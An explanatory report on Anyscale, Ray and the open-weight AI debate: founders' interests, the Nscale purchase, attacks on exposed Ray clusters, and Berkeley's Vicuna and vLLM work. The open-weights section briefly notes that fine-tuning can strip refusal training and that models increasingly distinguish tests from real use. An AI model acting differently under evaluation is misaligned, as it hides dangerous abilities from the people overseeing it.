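# Anyscale, Ion Stoica and Robert Nishihara on open-source AI and open weights

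## Who is speaking, and what "open" means

Anyscale is a San Francisco software company that sells tools for running artificial intelligence (AI) programs across many computers at once. Robert Nishihara, Philipp Moritz and Ion Stoica founded it in 2019 to build a business around Ray, a free program they had created at the University of California, Berkeley. Stoica and Nishihara have publicly argued for open AI software, and Stoica's research groups at Berkeley have released models and tools that anyone may download. In the wider debate about how much of an AI system its developer should give away, people use "open" to mean several different things, and the founders make money from some of them.

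### Ray and the business built on it

Many AI jobs are too big for one machine. Training a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and even a routine task, such as running ten million product photographs through an image classifier, takes far too long on a single computer. These jobs usually run on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. Somebody has to write the code that splits up the job, sends each piece to a machine with a free processor, collects the results and reruns any work lost when a machine fails.

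Ray takes over most of that work. A programmer writes an ordinary function in Python, the language most AI researchers use, and adds a short marker to show that it may run elsewhere. Each call becomes a task. Ray finds a machine with room for the task, stores the result where other tasks can reach it, and can run the task again if the machine fails. For work that has to keep something in memory between calls, such as a loaded model that answers requests, Ray keeps a process running. Much the same code can run on a laptop or on a few thousand machines. Ray contains no AI model. Engineers use it to prepare data, train models and run finished ones, which is called inference.

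For some years it wasn't obvious that many companies needed this. In a July 2024 post on Anyscale's site, Nishihara recalled that people most often asked whether a single machine would be enough, and he credited ChatGPT with settling the question. By then Anyscale (2024) could name Uber, Pinterest and Ant Group as users of Ray, along with OpenAI, which had trained GPT-4 with it. The Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti (2024), in *Anyscale, software provider for OpenAI and other major firms, hires new CEO*, reported Nishihara's count of about 120,000 clusters running Ray each week. That figure comes from the company and measures use of a free program, not the number of paying customers.

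Ray's licence lets anyone use the program and sell services based on it. Albergotti noted that Amazon Web Services was already selling such services in 2024. Anyscale therefore has to charge for something the free program lacks. According to Runtime's *Anyscale*, a newsletter article from the following month, the company sells a managed version of Ray with extra features for large businesses: clusters that grow and shrink automatically, and security and governance controls. This is a form of open core, a business model in which a company sells proprietary features on top of free software.

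Anyscale's business model gives it a reason to want Ray used everywhere, even though some of the firms that adopt it will pay Amazon instead. Stoica had made the same bet with Databricks, which he co-founded in 2013 to commercialise Spark, an earlier open-source program from Berkeley for processing large amounts of data. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with him opens with a clip, presumably in his voice, that explains the reasoning: "if Spark wins, we are going to win."

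### The speakers and their interests

Stoica holds the most positions. He is a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and Anyscale describes him as its executive chairman and the first chief executive of Databricks. A 2026 speaker biography from RAISE Summit, a technology conference, lists him as executive chairman of both companies. money.ro's *Ați auzit de Anyscale?* (2026) reported that he was due to keep the Anyscale post after the company's sale to the cloud provider Nscale, announced in July 2026.

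He is also a co-founder of Arena, formerly LMArena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. *Arena*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, lists him as chairman and gives 2025 as the founding year. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) dates the company to 2023 and credits two Berkeley researchers. The earlier date is probably that of the academic project the company grew out of.

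Nishihara was Anyscale's chief executive until 31 July 2024. He told Albergotti that his heart wasn't in making sales pitches, and that about six months earlier he had suggested the board hire someone experienced to raise revenue while he worked on the product. He stayed on to work on the product, and has since spoken as a co-founder rather than as chief executive. His successor, Keerti Melkote, who had earlier founded the networking firm Aruba Networks, was still chief executive when Nscale (2026) announced the purchase two years later.

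The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Anyscale and Arena. It led Anyscale's first large investment round, $20.6 million in 2019. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz was on Anyscale's board when Melkote arrived. SiliconANGLE reported that the firm also joined the $150 million round LMArena announced in January 2026.

These interests point mostly towards open models. A business that sends its questions to a closed model, meaning one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, leaves the machines and the scheduling to that owner. A business that downloads a model and runs it needs both, and may well pay Anyscale for the software. Nscale made this part of its case for the purchase, saying the combined company would help customers adapt language models to their own data and run AI agents "in-house using open-source models". So a good free model is likely to bring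 Anyscale trade. But the makers of closed models also use Ray, and Arena's rankings are useful to them too, so Stoica in particular has something to gain from both camps. When either man praises open software, he is to some extent praising his own product, though that doesn't settle whether his arguments are right.

### Three things called "open"

The first is open infrastructure, which is freely licensed software for training and running models. It includes Ray, PyTorch (a widely used toolkit for building models) and vLLM (a program begun at Berkeley that runs language models efficiently). A company can use all three to build a model and still keep that model private.

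Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these numbers, and most of the money goes into it. The trained weights are a file that someone can copy. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer has published anything else. The most powerful open-weight models in August 2026 were Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

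Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the code and the data information that an outsider would need to study the model and rebuild it. James Landay, a director of the Stanford institute, calls open weights without these "open distribution". Nobody can tell from the weights alone which documents were used in training. A researcher who has only the weights may see, for example, that the model treats one culture's assumptions as universal, but cannot trace this to the training data. The institute's own standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires a developer to release the code, the tooling and the training data. However, that standard accepts a thoroughly documented and auditable account of the data in place of the data itself. According to the article, AI has no settled vocabulary like that of free software.

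People often use these terms interchangeably. When a cloud company talks about "open-source models", it usually means models with open weights. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute* (2025) uses "open source AI" for a software stack that includes no models. It was published when Anyscale transferred Ray to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025. Nishihara said the move would keep Ray "an open, community-driven backbone for developers and their organizations". He was endorsing open infrastructure, which people can support whether they want leading laboratories to publish all their weights or none.

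A company can use open tools and still keep its models closed. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself, but Albergotti quotes its co-founder Greg Brockman telling an Anyscale audience that Ray was "by far the winner" among the half-dozen or so projects OpenAI had looked at.

### The dispute over releasing weights

The policy dispute is about model weights, and hardly anyone objects to Ray being free. In a July 2026 open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned the US government against restricting open-weight models too early.

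Supporters of release argue that anyone who has the weights can test a model without its owner's permission and inspect its internal workings as well as its answers. They can also adapt it. A hospital, for example, could train a downloaded model further on its own records without sending them elsewhere. Supporters also expect release to increase competition, because several firms can offer the same open model, which makes it hard for any of them to overcharge. Stanford HAI reports Landay's complaint that a few companies decide who gets access to closed models, at what price, and with whose values built in. He adds that closed systems can fail or suffer breaches without outsiders being able to detect it.

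The main objection is that release is irreversible. If the owner of a closed model discovers a problem, it can change the model, block an abusive customer or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make people delete the copies they already have.

The safeguards don't reliably stay in place once the weights are released either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the weights, and someone who has the weights can adjust them again. A modest amount of further training on examples of compliance can be enough to undo the refusal training. Developers also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but the filters are separate programs that a person running a private copy can leave out.

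How much this matters depends on what the safeguards prevent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. A company that discovers such an ability after release can still withdraw the model if it is closed.

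The ability to withdraw a model also has a drawback. In 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Someone worried about misuse would want that kind of control. Stanford HAI reports that Landay draws the opposite lesson, that people who rely on a closed model can lose it overnight in a quarrel between governments. Both readings seem correct, and both rest on the fact that closed models can be withdrawn.

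Much of the argument therefore turns on marginal risk: the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. Written as a difference between two expected amounts of harm, it is

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

The second term, the baseline, matters a lot. Convincing scam emails may do great harm, but releasing a model that writes them adds little risk if criminals can already get them from other models or write them themselves. A model that could talk a novice through a step in making a pathogen, when no available tool or textbook could, adds a great deal of risk even if very few people ever try.

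People who accept this definition of marginal risk can still disagree about the baseline. It depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models hold up, because if users can easily get around a closed model's refusals, an open one adds less risk. The baseline also changes over time, since each released model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next release. Ten releases in a row could each add a small amount of risk that looks acceptable, while the total grew large. Supporters of release fairly reply that holding back one model achieves little when a comparable one can already be downloaded. Because a release can't be reversed, its harm includes whatever people do with the model years later, using tools that don't exist yet. A decision about release also has to weigh the marginal risk against the benefits.

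### Whose view a statement expresses

Stoica and Nishihara are connected to many companies and investors, so it is easy to attribute other people's opinions to them. A statement counts as Stoica's or Nishihara's own if he signed or spoke it. This includes the text of a joint letter, but not what his co-signatories say elsewhere. It also includes quotations in press releases, although communications staff often polish these, and an interview is usually a better guide to what a person thinks.

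A company's signature on a letter does not count as its founders' view. Companies sign letters for commercial reasons, and a founder may have disagreed or had no part in the decision. Nishihara has not run Anyscale since 2024, and Stoica chairs companies that other people manage day to day. An investor's letter is even weaker evidence, because Andreessen Horowitz can invest in Anyscale and Arena without Stoica sharing its politics.

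If Stoica's laboratory publishes a model's weights, that is good evidence that he was content to see that model released, given its abilities at the time, but it doesn't show what he would want done with a much more capable one.

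## Ray: open infrastructure and the company that sells it

The founders' case for open infrastructure is easiest to judge through Ray, which they created, released as open source and then had to build a business on. In October 2025 Anyscale transferred Ray to a foundation. Nine months later the company agreed to sell itself to Nscale, which owns data centres and benefits when more people use them.

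### Four layers of free software

Anyscale promotes Ray as one layer in a stack of free programs. The bottom layer is Kubernetes, which began at Google. It starts programs on a group of machines, restarts programs that crash and adds machines when demand rises. Ray divides an AI job among the machines. PyTorch does the arithmetic of training, and vLLM runs a trained model to answer many requests at once.

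Kubernetes and Ray both decide what runs where, but they differ mostly in scale. Kubernetes places whole programs, which may run for months, and tracks little of what happens inside them. Ray places the small pieces of work within a program, some of which finish in milliseconds, and tracks which piece needs which result. Chris Aniszczyk, technology chief of the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, called the two "naturally complementary" when the Linux Foundation announced Ray's transfer.

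Reinforcement learning can use all four layers at once. A language model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. vLLM generates the attempts and PyTorch adjusts the weights. The new weights then have to reach the machines running vLLM before the next round can start. Ray coordinates all this, and Kubernetes keeps the machines running. If one stage is slow, expensive processors sit idle, so scheduling has a real effect on the bill. Nishihara opened Ray Summit, the company's conference, with work of this kind in August 2026. According to Anyscale, reinforcement learning had by then turned from a research topic into an engineering problem.

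### Why share the layers?

Nishihara's own argument is about effort: he said in the transfer announcement that Ray's goal was to "make distributed computing as straightforward as writing Python code". A company that builds its own system for spreading work across machines has to maintain it for years, and few companies gain anything from having a different system from other companies.

Shared layers also save work between projects. If engineers want five model-building tools to run on four kinds of processor, connecting each tool to each processor takes twenty pieces of software. Connecting them all to one shared layer takes nine, and adding a new processor takes one more rather than five. Real systems are messier, but this saving is why chip makers improve a program they don't own. Anyscale credits engineers from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba with recent improvements to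 Ray, including better support for Google's own processors and scheduling that accounts for how the machines are wired together.

The evidence that this speeds up innovation is weaker than the evidence that people use Ray. The Linux Foundation counted more than 237 million downloads by October 2025, a number that includes automated installations and repeat downloads. Anyscale says developers used Ray to build several families of leading models, including Z.ai's GLM and Nvidia's Nemotron. That shows Ray can do the job, but not how much longer the job would have taken with other software.

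The other argument is about avoiding lock-in. A company that writes its programs for one cloud provider's private scheduling service must rewrite them if it leaves, while programs written for Ray can, in principle, move to another provider or to the company's own machines. In the announcement, the Linux Foundation promises that developers can avoid "being locked into proprietary tools". Anyscale has since written that Ray's value as a standard "depends on it being fully open, neutral, and portable".

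Stoica had made a version of the argument in *From Cloud Computing to Sky Computing* (2021), written with his Berkeley colleague Scott Shenker. They imagined a market in which customers could move work among clouds almost without noticing, much as internet traffic crosses many companies' networks. Free software that runs on every cloud would supply much of what was needed, but they thought "the barriers are more economic than technical". Cloud providers charge customers for moving data out, and large providers have little reason to make leaving easy, so Stoica and Shenker proposed that some clouds agree to exchange data free of charge.

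This position is more careful than the one in the press release. Portable code does little to help a company that keeps an enormous video archive with one provider and would have to pay a lot to move it out. Ray also creates some dependence, since a program written around Ray's functions needs Ray to run. This dependence is milder because several companies can host Ray and anyone can maintain a copy.

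### What the PyTorch Foundation received

On 22 October 2025 Ray became a hosted project of the PyTorch Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that already hosted PyTorch, vLLM and DeepSpeed, which is used to train large models. Nishihara, whose goal is to make distributed computing simple, said that joining "helps us stay true to that mission". Uber, a large user of Ray, welcomed the prospect of "continued growth under open governance".

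The transfer changed less about ownership than the word might suggest, since the code was already free to all. When a company gives a project to the Linux Foundation, the foundation usually takes over the project's name and trademarks, and a technical committee runs it under a written charter. Contributors normally keep the copyright in what they wrote and license it to everyone. The announcement of Ray's transfer gives no details on any of this, including who holds the trademark, who votes on technical decisions, or how many of those votes belong to Anyscale employees.

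PyTorch Foundation (2026) listed nine new members, ranging from small AI companies to Carnegie Mellon University, and the foundation's director, Mark Collier, spoke of building AI tools "collaboratively in a vendor-neutral environment". Vendor-neutral here should mean that no single vendor is in charge. The foundation still depends on vendors, because companies fund it and employ many of the people who write the software.

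Anyscale kept its staff, its customers and its commercial platform, including the parts of its software that it had never made free.

### The faster version

On a page where Microsoft advertises Anyscale's service on its Azure cloud, Nishihara describes Ray as open source and says that Anyscale adds "a performance-enhanced runtime, developer tooling, and managed operations", which it sells. A runtime is the software that carries out a program's instructions. Anyscale introduced its proprietary runtime, RayTurbo, in 2024, and it runs programs written for the free version of Ray faster than Ray does. The managed service also decides which jobs run first when processors are scarce, and it connects to the login and billing systems that Azure customers already use.

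Compatibility makes this arrangement tolerable for customers. A company can stop paying Anyscale and run its existing code on free Ray. It would lose the extra speed, and its own engineers would have to take over the operations Anyscale managed. The more the company relies on that speed and management, the harder it is to leave.

When an Anyscale engineer finds a way to make Ray process images twice as fast, for example, the company faces an awkward choice between giving the improvement to everyone and keeping it for paying customers. Sharing it helps Ray spread, which is the bet Stoica had already made with Spark, but gives customers less reason to pay. If Anyscale keeps such improvements to itself, free Ray can become the standard and still be noticeably worse than the paid version. Foundation governance doesn't settle this, because a technical committee can accept or reject contributions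 but can't require Anyscale to make them.

Anyscale has a reason to keep some improvements proprietary. It has to pay its engineers, and if it gave away every improvement, it might not last long enough to make many more. Whether it has struck a fair balance depends on how the gap between the free and paid versions of Ray changes over time, which outsiders could measure by running the same jobs on both.

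### Nscale's offer and its promises

Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out AI processors, agreed on 30 July 2026 to buy Anyscale. The companies did not disclose the terms. The widely repeated price of about $1.65 billion comes from Bloomberg, which cited one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026).

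The deal needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected it to close in the second half of 2026. Neither appears to have announced its completion by early December.

Nscale fairly clearly bought Anyscale to depend less on renting out processors. A company that does only that competes largely on price and availability, and its customers can leave for a cheaper rival. The purchase takes Nscale into the software that determines how much work each chip does, as Dina (2026) explained in *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*. Nscale already sold managed versions of Kubernetes and of Slurm, another free program for sharing out a cluster's machines, and planned to offer Anyscale's software alongside them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale buys AI infrastructure optimization startup Anyscale for reported $1.65B* (2026).

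Nscale said that Anyscale would keep its brand and that customers would "remain free to choose the infrastructure", with Nscale's machines as an added option. Nscale also said it would join the PyTorch Foundation. Anyscale wrote that its platform would still run on all the major clouds after the sale, and that the two companies would "invest heavily in maintaining and improving Ray". The announcements contain no time limits or spending figures for these commitments, and no recourse for customers if Nscale changes its mind.

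BTW Media sees a tension between the promise of many clouds and Nscale's plan to own everything from power supply to software. Anyscale's explanation of why it wanted to join Nscale adds to this tension. The argument for shared layers is that a customer can swap one part without disturbing the rest, but Anyscale wrote that "optimizing one layer at a time is no longer enough" and that software and hardware now need to be designed together.

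The two arguments can be reconciled up to a point. If Nscale's engineers improve how Ray runs on the newest Nvidia machines and add those improvements to the free version, every cloud that buys the machines benefits. If they put the improvements into the proprietary runtime, or design them around the layout of Nscale's data centers, Ray will still run on other clouds but will run best in Nscale's data centers. Customers could then be free to choose, as Nscale promised, but find that only one option made financial sense.

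### Does the foundation protect users?

Nobody can withdraw the permission that Ray's licence gives people to use versions they have already received. Unhappy users could also fork the code, meaning copy it and develop it separately.

The foundation mainly adds protection against a change in the licence terms for future versions. HashiCorp made such a change in 2023, when it put new versions of Terraform, its popular tool for setting up cloud systems, under a more restrictive licence, and Redis did the same with its database in 2024. In both cases users and rival companies started forks, OpenTofu and Valkey, under the Linux Foundation. A new owner of Anyscale would find it harder to do this with Ray, assuming the foundation holds the name and the project's charter fixes the licence. Nscale could still sell a closed product based on Ray, as Anyscale already does, but it could not easily call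 that product the official Ray.

The foundation can't make Nscale pay people to work on Ray. About 200 Anyscale employees were to join the buyer, presumably including many of the people who know the code best. Their pay would then depend on a company that is growing fast on borrowed money. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 to $5.5 billion at the end of September, and that it lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of the year on expected revenue of $307.5 million. Nscale told investors it would need more capital, and free software is easy to cut when money is short. The losses need not mean the company is in trouble, though, because it also had some $105.8 billion in active and signed contracts.

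Nscale's customers may also influence how Ray develops. Nscale's largest customer is Anthropic, under a deal worth up to about $44.6 billion. Such influence isn't improper, and features built for one big customer often help others, but a university laboratory with forty processors may still find that its problems get low priority.

Ray's best protection is probably the other companies that rely on it. Engineers at Google, Nvidia and Microsoft already contribute, and those companies have good reasons to continue if Nscale loses interest. How well they could manage without Anyscale's staff depends on how much of the difficult work those staff do now. Neither the foundation nor Anyscale gave that share when announcing the transfer or the sale. Anyscale did write that it would "seek to expand project governance", which suggests it thought outsiders should have a larger role.

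### The attacks on exposed clusters

Supporters of open-source software often argue that it is more secure because anyone can inspect the code and report problems. Ray has been a hard test of that argument.

Ray is designed to run whatever programs its users send it. For years it did not check who was sending them, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could use it. In 2023 outside researchers reported this and several other weaknesses to Anyscale, which fixed the others but not this one. The company replied that the lack of a check was a long-standing design decision, that Ray's documentation included instructions to keep clusters inside a private, trusted network, and that it planned to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the problem as disputed.

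In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, reported that intruders had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. It found hundreds of compromised clusters. The intruders had used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency and could get at passwords, access keys and, in some cases, the companies' models and data. Anyscale did not change its view of the design, but it released a tool that lets users check whether outsiders can reach their cluster.

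In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and take over others. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Those servers were not necessarily compromised, and Oligo has a commercial interest in alarming figures. But some users were plainly leaving their clusters exposed despite the documentation.

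Anyscale's position has some merit, because Ray is designed to run other people's code and engineers often build internal systems on the assumption that a protected network surrounds them. But many of Ray's users are AI researchers with little experience of network security, and a warning in the documentation doesn't help users who haven't read it. The "disputed" label also mattered because, as Oligo pointed out, some security scanners skip entries marked that way, so a company could check its systems, find no problem and remain exposed.

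Openness let outsiders study the code and describe the weakness publicly before Oligo's first report, but it did not help them get the default changed, because Ray's maintainers disagreed that there was anything to fix. This is uncomfortable because Anyscale charges for security controls and so, like any open-core company in that position, has an incentive to leave them out of its free software. There is no evidence that it left the check out of free Ray to sell more subscriptions, and the design goes back to Ray's origins as research software.

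Ray moved to the PyTorch Foundation a month before Oligo's second report, but the move could not protect clusters that were already exposed. In late 2025 a new version of Ray added token authentication. It was optional at first, so it protected only users who installed that version and turned it on.

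## Open models in Anyscale's products and Stoica's research

Ray runs closed models as readily as open ones, but in 2023 Anyscale also started selling access to open models. It argued that they cost less than closed ones and that customers could adapt them and would not depend on one supplier. Meanwhile, Stoica's students at Berkeley were using weights released by Meta to build a cheap chatbot and a faster way to run language models.

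### Anyscale Endpoints

Anyscale launched Endpoints on 18 September 2023. The service ran open-weight models on machines that Anyscale managed, so developers could query the models over the internet without handling the weights. The main model was Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. Its largest version, with 70 billion weights, cost $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words). Anyscale (2023) said Endpoints cost less than half as much as comparable closed services for general work, and up to ten times less for some tasks.

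Nishihara predicted in TechTarget's *New Anyscale service enables fine tuning of open source LLMs* that open models would "become the default ways to power most business applications". He accepted that closed models still performed better, but thought fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular job, could close the gap. A small model may then do that job as well as a much larger one while using fewer processors. In *Anyscale and Meta Collaborate to Advance the Llama-2 Ecosystem*, Nishihara and Joe Spisak (2023) wrote that even the smallest Llama 2 could beat GPT-4 at writing database queries after fine-tuning, but that the benefit depended on the problem. Spisak worked on Llama at Meta, so both men had a product to promote.

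A month earlier, OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, a closed model, but unlike users of an open model, they could not download the fine-tuned model. For customers worried about their data, Anyscale sold a private version of Endpoints that ran in their own cloud accounts, according to VentureBeat's *Anyscale optimizes open source AI deployments with Endpoints*.

Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that closed models were likely to produce benefits sooner, partly because open ones took more skill to use. Anyscale Endpoints removed much of that difficulty, but its customers depended on a supplier, as users of closed models do.

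Anyscale's Waleed Kadous (2023), in *LLMs In Production*, listed "vendor lock-in" among the obstacles between a demonstration and a working product. Moving from OpenAI to Endpoints was easy. Anyscale's *Migrate from OpenAI* gave four steps, in which the customer changed two settings and the model's name and then adjusted a few options. The move was easy because Anyscale had copied OpenAI's interface, and this had little to do with open weights. A rival that copied the same interface could take Anyscale's customers just as quickly. Open weights help because several companies can host the identical model, so a customer who changes host doesn't have to learn a new model's quirks.

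On 7 May 2024 Anyscale stopped supporting the standard Llama 2 models on Endpoints and redirected requests for them to Llama 3, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 1 August it ended shared access and offered models only through its main platform, where customers rent dedicated machines by the second. The $1 price had lasted less than eleven months. Dedicated machines can suit a company with heavy, steady traffic, but one that sends a few hundred questions a day would pay for processors that mostly sat idle. Anyone who still wanted Llama 2 could download it or find another host, options that customers of a withdrawn closed model don't have.

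### Llama 2 against GPT-4

Anyscale's most specific claim for open models came from a test published a few weeks before the launch. *Llama 2 is about as factually accurate as GPT-4 for summaries* (Kadous, 2023) used 373 sentences from news reports. Earlier researchers had paired each sentence with an accurate and an inaccurate summary, and the model had to pick the accurate one. For example, the inaccurate summary of a sentence about tensions between two rivals for a politician's ear said the tensions were inside the ear.

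On the first run, GPT-3.5 chose the accurate summary 360 times, which Kadous thought was too good to be true. The accurate summary had always come first, and when he put it second, the score fell to 206. He then asked every question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule.

| Model | Right in both orders | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second summary both times |
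|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 81.8% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 58.7% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.9% | 0.3% | 87.9% |

The gap between GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 is about 14 sentences out of 373. That could be chance, but a real difference of several percentage points would fit the data just as well. People scored 84% in earlier research.

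The claim that Llama 2 was 30 times cheaper comes from a separate calculation using list prices. OpenAI then charged $30 per million tokens of input to GPT-4 and $60 per million tokens of output, while Anyscale charged $1 for either. Llama 2 needs about 19% more tokens for the same English text. If a summary is a fraction $s$ of the length of the original, then

$$\frac{\text{GPT-4 cost}}{\text{Llama 2 cost}} = \frac{30 + 60s}{1.19\,(1+s)}$$

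For a summary one fifth as long as the original, GPT-4 costs about 29 times as much as Llama 2. Kadous gave the example of an email company that has to summarise 50,000 threads for each new user, which would cost $2,740 with GPT-4 or $95 with Llama 2.

The ratio assumes that both models write equally long summaries. In the test, GPT-4 usually replied with a single letter while Llama 2 explained its choice at length, so GPT-4 cost only 18 times as much as Llama 2. Llama 2 cost about 10% more than GPT-3.5.

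A test like this can show that a cheaper model is worth trying for one routine job. Kadous published the code, so buyers could rerun it. But the models were choosing between summaries, not writing them, and he had to assume that a model good at spotting errors would also make fewer. Another Anyscale test, *LLM-based summarization*, gives some reason for doubt. It compared written summaries of legislation, and GPT-4 beat Llama 2 by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, possibly because it had seen the legislation in training. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that Anyscale, which sold access to Llama 2, was not an unbiased source. The $1 was also a new service's price, which may have been less than the cost of running the model.

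### The gap in late 2026

All the models in that test are long obsolete. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The difference on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

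The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, but the private tests may also measure harder skills.

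A lag of a few months matters less once an open model is good enough for the work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work.

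The price advantage has shrunk since 2023, at least for a typical open model. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token. The median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. By then GPT-5.2 was seven months old and no longer OpenAI's best model. These prices are per token, so a model that uses more tokens can lose much of its advantage, as happened with Llama 2's long-winded answers. A buyer in late 2026 can still save a lot with an open model, but the savings depend on the model and the job.

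### Vicuna

In March 2023 a group of students at Berkeley and other universities, with Stoica as one of three advisers, released a chatbot called Vicuna. They started from LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, which could continue a text but had not been trained to act as an assistant. According to the group's own account, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned the version with 13 billion weights on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight processors and cost about $300. It would have cost around $1,000 without SkyPilot, a Berkeley program that finds cheap spare machines across different clouds, much as Stoica's sky-computing proposal envisioned.

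Meta had spent 135,000 processor-hours training the original LLaMA model, and the students used fewer than 200 to turn it into Vicuna. They could never have paid for Meta's training themselves, so Vicuna is good evidence that released weights let people with little money try out ideas. It is also evidence that an open model can depend heavily on a closed one, because the students trained it on conversations from ChatGPT. They released Vicuna's weights and code for non-commercial use but kept the conversations private, so Vicuna was not strictly open source.

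They announced that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisked note describing the test as a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". GPT-4 helped write 80 questions and then marked the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT scored 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score.

Many of the same people then tested how reliable GPT-4 was as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, or 3 of 20 when it had a correct solution for comparison. But after they corrected for order, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

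Even human judges can prefer an answer that is wrong. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models trained on ChatGPT's output, including ShareGPT conversations. Human raters liked the models' fluent, confident style, which resembled ChatGPT's, but the models were weak on facts. Adding more general conversations to the training data did not improve their answers to factual questions. Part of Vicuna's 92% score probably came from sounding like ChatGPT.

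### vLLM

vLLM came out of the same Berkeley circle a few months later, and makes a stronger case for open release. A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each one it uses numbers it has already computed for all the earlier tokens. These numbers, the key-value cache, take up a lot of memory. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, a paper Stoica co-wrote, calculated that OPT-13B, another Meta model, needs 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. On a processor with 40 gigabytes, most of which the weights already fill, there is room for about seven such conversations at once.

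Earlier programs wasted much of that room because they couldn't know how long an answer would be. They reserved one continuous block of memory for the longest possible answer, so a fifty-word reply might tie up space for two thousand words. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in these programs held anything useful.

Their solution borrows from how operating systems manage memory. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks, normally 16 tokens each, and assigns a new block only when a conversation has filled its last one, so at most 15 token spaces per conversation go unused. The blocks can be anywhere in memory because vLLM keeps a table of which ones belong to which conversation. If a user asks for several answers to one question, the answers can share the blocks that hold the question.

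Kwon and colleagues report that vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems without making users wait longer. A machine that handles three times as many requests does each for a third of the cost. The gain was smaller when texts were short and memory was plentiful, and it depended on which system vLLM was compared with. One of those systems, Orca, was not publicly available, so the Berkeley team wrote its own version, and the real Orca might have done somewhat better or worse.

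Because vLLM's code was public, other researchers could find its weak points. Looking up scattered blocks slows one step of the computation by 20% to 26% in the team's own measurements. In *vAttention*, posted eight months after the vLLM paper, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM's code for this step ran up to 2.8 times slower than a leading alternative. They proposed a way to save memory without rewriting the code for that step.

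Open weights also let the Berkeley team run OPT and LLaMA itself and rearrange their memory, which it could not have done with GPT-4. Makers of closed models could also use the published method, so vLLM shows that openness speeds up research, but not that it helps open models catch up. Anyscale, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Microsoft all helped fund the work.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

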